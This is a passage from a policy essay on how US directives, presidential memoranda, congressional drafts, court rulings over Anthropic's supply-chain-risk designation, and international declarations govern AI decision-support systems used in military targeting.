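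A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Few lawyers would disagree, but the statement leaves open who in the chain is responsible for a false description that everyone reasonably believed. The Belgrade case suggests it may be that no one is responsible.

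### Does advice need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by it but reviews new weapons under its own policy. The treaty doesn't specify whether Maven needs a review, as a missile clearly does, or is exempt, like a word processor.

On the narrow view, a means of warfare has to cause harm, and a ranked list harms nobody until a person acts on it. On the wider view, software that shapes whom an army attacks is part of its method of fighting. Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision support systems. The wider view fits the way armies now use these systems, but it needs a limit, since weather forecasts also influence attacks. One workable test is whether the software provides information that a commander needs to comply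 with the law, such as what a building is or how many civilians are inside.

Even then, an ordinary review would probably approve almost everything, because decision support is rarely unlawful in all circumstances. The product may also change within weeks of the review. The benefit would come from the conditions reviewers attach to their approval. For example, a lawyer could approve a detector for open desert, require a fresh image for any building in a town, and require another review when the supplier replaces the model.

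### A directive about weapons

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate".

| System | What it does | Does the human judgment rule apply? | Must senior officials approve it? |
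|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets once someone activates it | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Attacks only targets that an operator selected | Yes | Usually not |
| Separate decision support system | Describes, ranks or recommends targets | No | No |

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks those selected. Oddly, this means the directive covers a ranking algorithm built into an armed drone, but not the same algorithm when it runs on a server at headquarters and an officer sends the result to a pilot.

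The Pentagon official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive's text, which allows weapons that pass the required reviews to select and attack targets without further human action.

Some analysts want to extend the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is now itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. This would bring Maven under rules on testing and human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update and notes that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

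A separate directive for decision support would probably be better. Much of Directive 3000.09 concerns whether a weapon works as intended, stays within its limits and stops on command. Those rules would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because the missiles apparently hit where planners had aimed them. A rule for decision support would need to address how old the sources are, what scores mean and how much time reviewers have. However, the Pentagon already has an office and a procedure for Directive 3000.09, and a new directive could take years.

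### The order to rewrite it

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing.

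It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. This is a useful standard for decision support. Central Command did not meet that standard in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, because it couldn't say whether AI had played a part.

The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders at every level answerable for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, mainly those of Americans, but it doesn't mention the accuracy of targets. The memorandum also orders training in the limits of AI systems and standard methods for testing them, both within 120 days. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

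NSPM-11 also cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance, which had addressed decision support directly. The guidance barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy within 90 days but doesn't say whether it should keep either rule. The loss of this guidance may be more relevant to decision support than Directive 3000.09, which has received the public attention.

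Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions a week later, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). In the two that mention AI decision support systems, he asked how the new directive would prevent the systems' targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire, and which staff were responsible for reducing the civilian harm the systems might cause. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the existing directive, so outsiders have no good baseline for judging a new one.

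The Pentagon has reportedly revised its targeting doctrine as well, though little public information is available. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of Western reporting on an internal document, says that humans initiate actions under the current rules but that the doctrine foresees a possible shift to AI initiating them under human control. Sputnik has an obvious interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, but it also quotes a Joint Staff spokesperson defending the changes as the result of several years of study, which suggests that the revision is real. If the summary is accurate, the doctrine is moving towards a system in which a person mainly supervises or vetoes the AI's actions, and the evidence on automation bias gives reason to worry about that.

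No new version of Directive 3000.09 appears to be public as of early December 2026. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the date of the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it hasn't released. Until a new text appears, the 2023 wording is the best public guide to American policy.

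Hegseth is already expanding the use of autonomous systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

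### What Congress has done

A directive is weaker than a statute in that the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress mostly legislates on military AI through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for 2026 calls for a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and for guidelines on buying new ones, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Such a framework could show how a language model performs on real intelligence summaries, but a commander couldn't use it to check whether a particular summary is right.

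The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

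Two of these provisions could matter greatly for decision support. Records of data and logic would preserve much of the provenance investigators need, if the final act covers software that only recommends targets. According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. Maven is meant for planning, so this wording applies to decision support much more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does.

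But the draft doesn't say what counts as appropriate judgment, so a commander could claim to have exercised it in 90 seconds. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. Over the summer, these provisions were still a committee's text, which Congress could change or drop.

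Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments, led the 2023 revision of the directive at the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about another update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that it could be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. His trust is easier to justify for weapons than for assessments, because it is obvious when a missile misses, but a wrong description may go unnoticed even after the missile hits.

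### What Anthropic refused

The contract dispute began in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The first four rows below come from the court's account of what followed, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

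| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new terms by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation |
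| 27 August | A district judge in California ruled a parallel designation unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upheld the first designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The two rulings concern designations under different statutes, although they look contradictory. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

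In April, the appeals court in Washington said Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but left the designation in place while it considered the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September, the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to treat Claude as a risk under a 2018 procurement law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

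Hegseth welcomed the September ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling stands while the full court considers whether to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

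### Should a supplier set limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that decisions in war belong to the elected president and Congress, and to the commanders who answer to them, rather than to Anthropic, which nobody elected. A company that can forbid a use can also dispute whether a given mission falls under the ban, and the definitions are unclear enough to make such disputes likely. An officer should not have to settle them with a supplier's lawyers in the middle of an operation. To address the fear that a supplier might switch a system off, NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend.

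That requirement helps reliability, because earlier test results cannot be relied on if a model changes without notice. It also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can warn the Pentagon but cannot withdraw the model on its own. The government would have to order any pause after a disaster.

Anthropic's side can answer that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does and may reasonably decline to sell it for work the model cannot do safely. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has since done. Designating the company a supply chain risk goes well beyond that, and other suppliers may decide it is dangerous to be frank about what their products shouldn't be used for. That would hurt militaries, which depend on suppliers to disclose faults.

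A contract that allows "any lawful use" also restricts the military only as much as the law does, and much of the American restraint on military AI is policy that the executive branch can change by itself. A supplier that agreed to the phrase in January also agreed to any use that later revisions of the rules would allow. This is a reason to prefer limits set by Congress to limits set by companies, since a company can also change its terms, and a competitor can offer looser ones.

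The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon didn't address decision support. Anthropic's two prohibitions didn't stop Claude from helping to propose targets in Iran, because humans approved the strikes. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of the company's terms, the school in Minab would still have been on the target list. More useful clauses would require the supplier to disclose known failures, give notice before changing a model and keep logs that investigators can read. These clauses wouldn't let a company veto a mission, so the Pentagon's main objection wouldn't apply.

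### Agreements between states

The broadest international text is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and asks states to make their systems' data sources and methods auditable by defence staff and to train users to resist automation bias. But it isn't binding, and nobody checks whether the states that endorsed it comply.

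Support for such texts has weakened among the largest military powers. The United States and China both joined the call to action at the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023. China did not join the more detailed blueprint agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

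The UN's main talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal with lethal autonomous weapons. They work by consensus, so one state can block a text. Decision support is largely outside their mandate because a person still chooses the target. The General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution, which created no obligations.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has argued for considering a process on decision support separate from the debate on autonomous weapons. Negotiators could then discuss old data, review times and training, which that debate tends to crowd out. States that will never give up autonomous weapons might still agree to record which strikes used AI. The main objection is that governments could pass difficult questions back and forth between the two forums, and the boundary between advice and action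 is already blurred. Verification would also be hard, because states that let foreign inspectors count missiles will not let them watch how long an officer looks at a screen. A modest process for sharing test methods and accident reports seems more achievable than a treaty.

Some allies already have rules that cover advice.

| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | AI applications should be understandable and traceable |
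| Britain's *Dependable AI in Defence* (2024) | Yes | Senior officers take responsibility for AI risks in their organisations |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No, it excludes military uses | Nothing for armed forces |

Because the British rules are internal instructions, a victim of a wrong assessment cannot easily enforce them in court, though commanders are not free to ignore them. NATO's principle of traceability will be the easiest to test, because the alliance itself has adopted Maven. An inspector could pick twenty targets from an exercise and ask the staff when someone last established what each building was.
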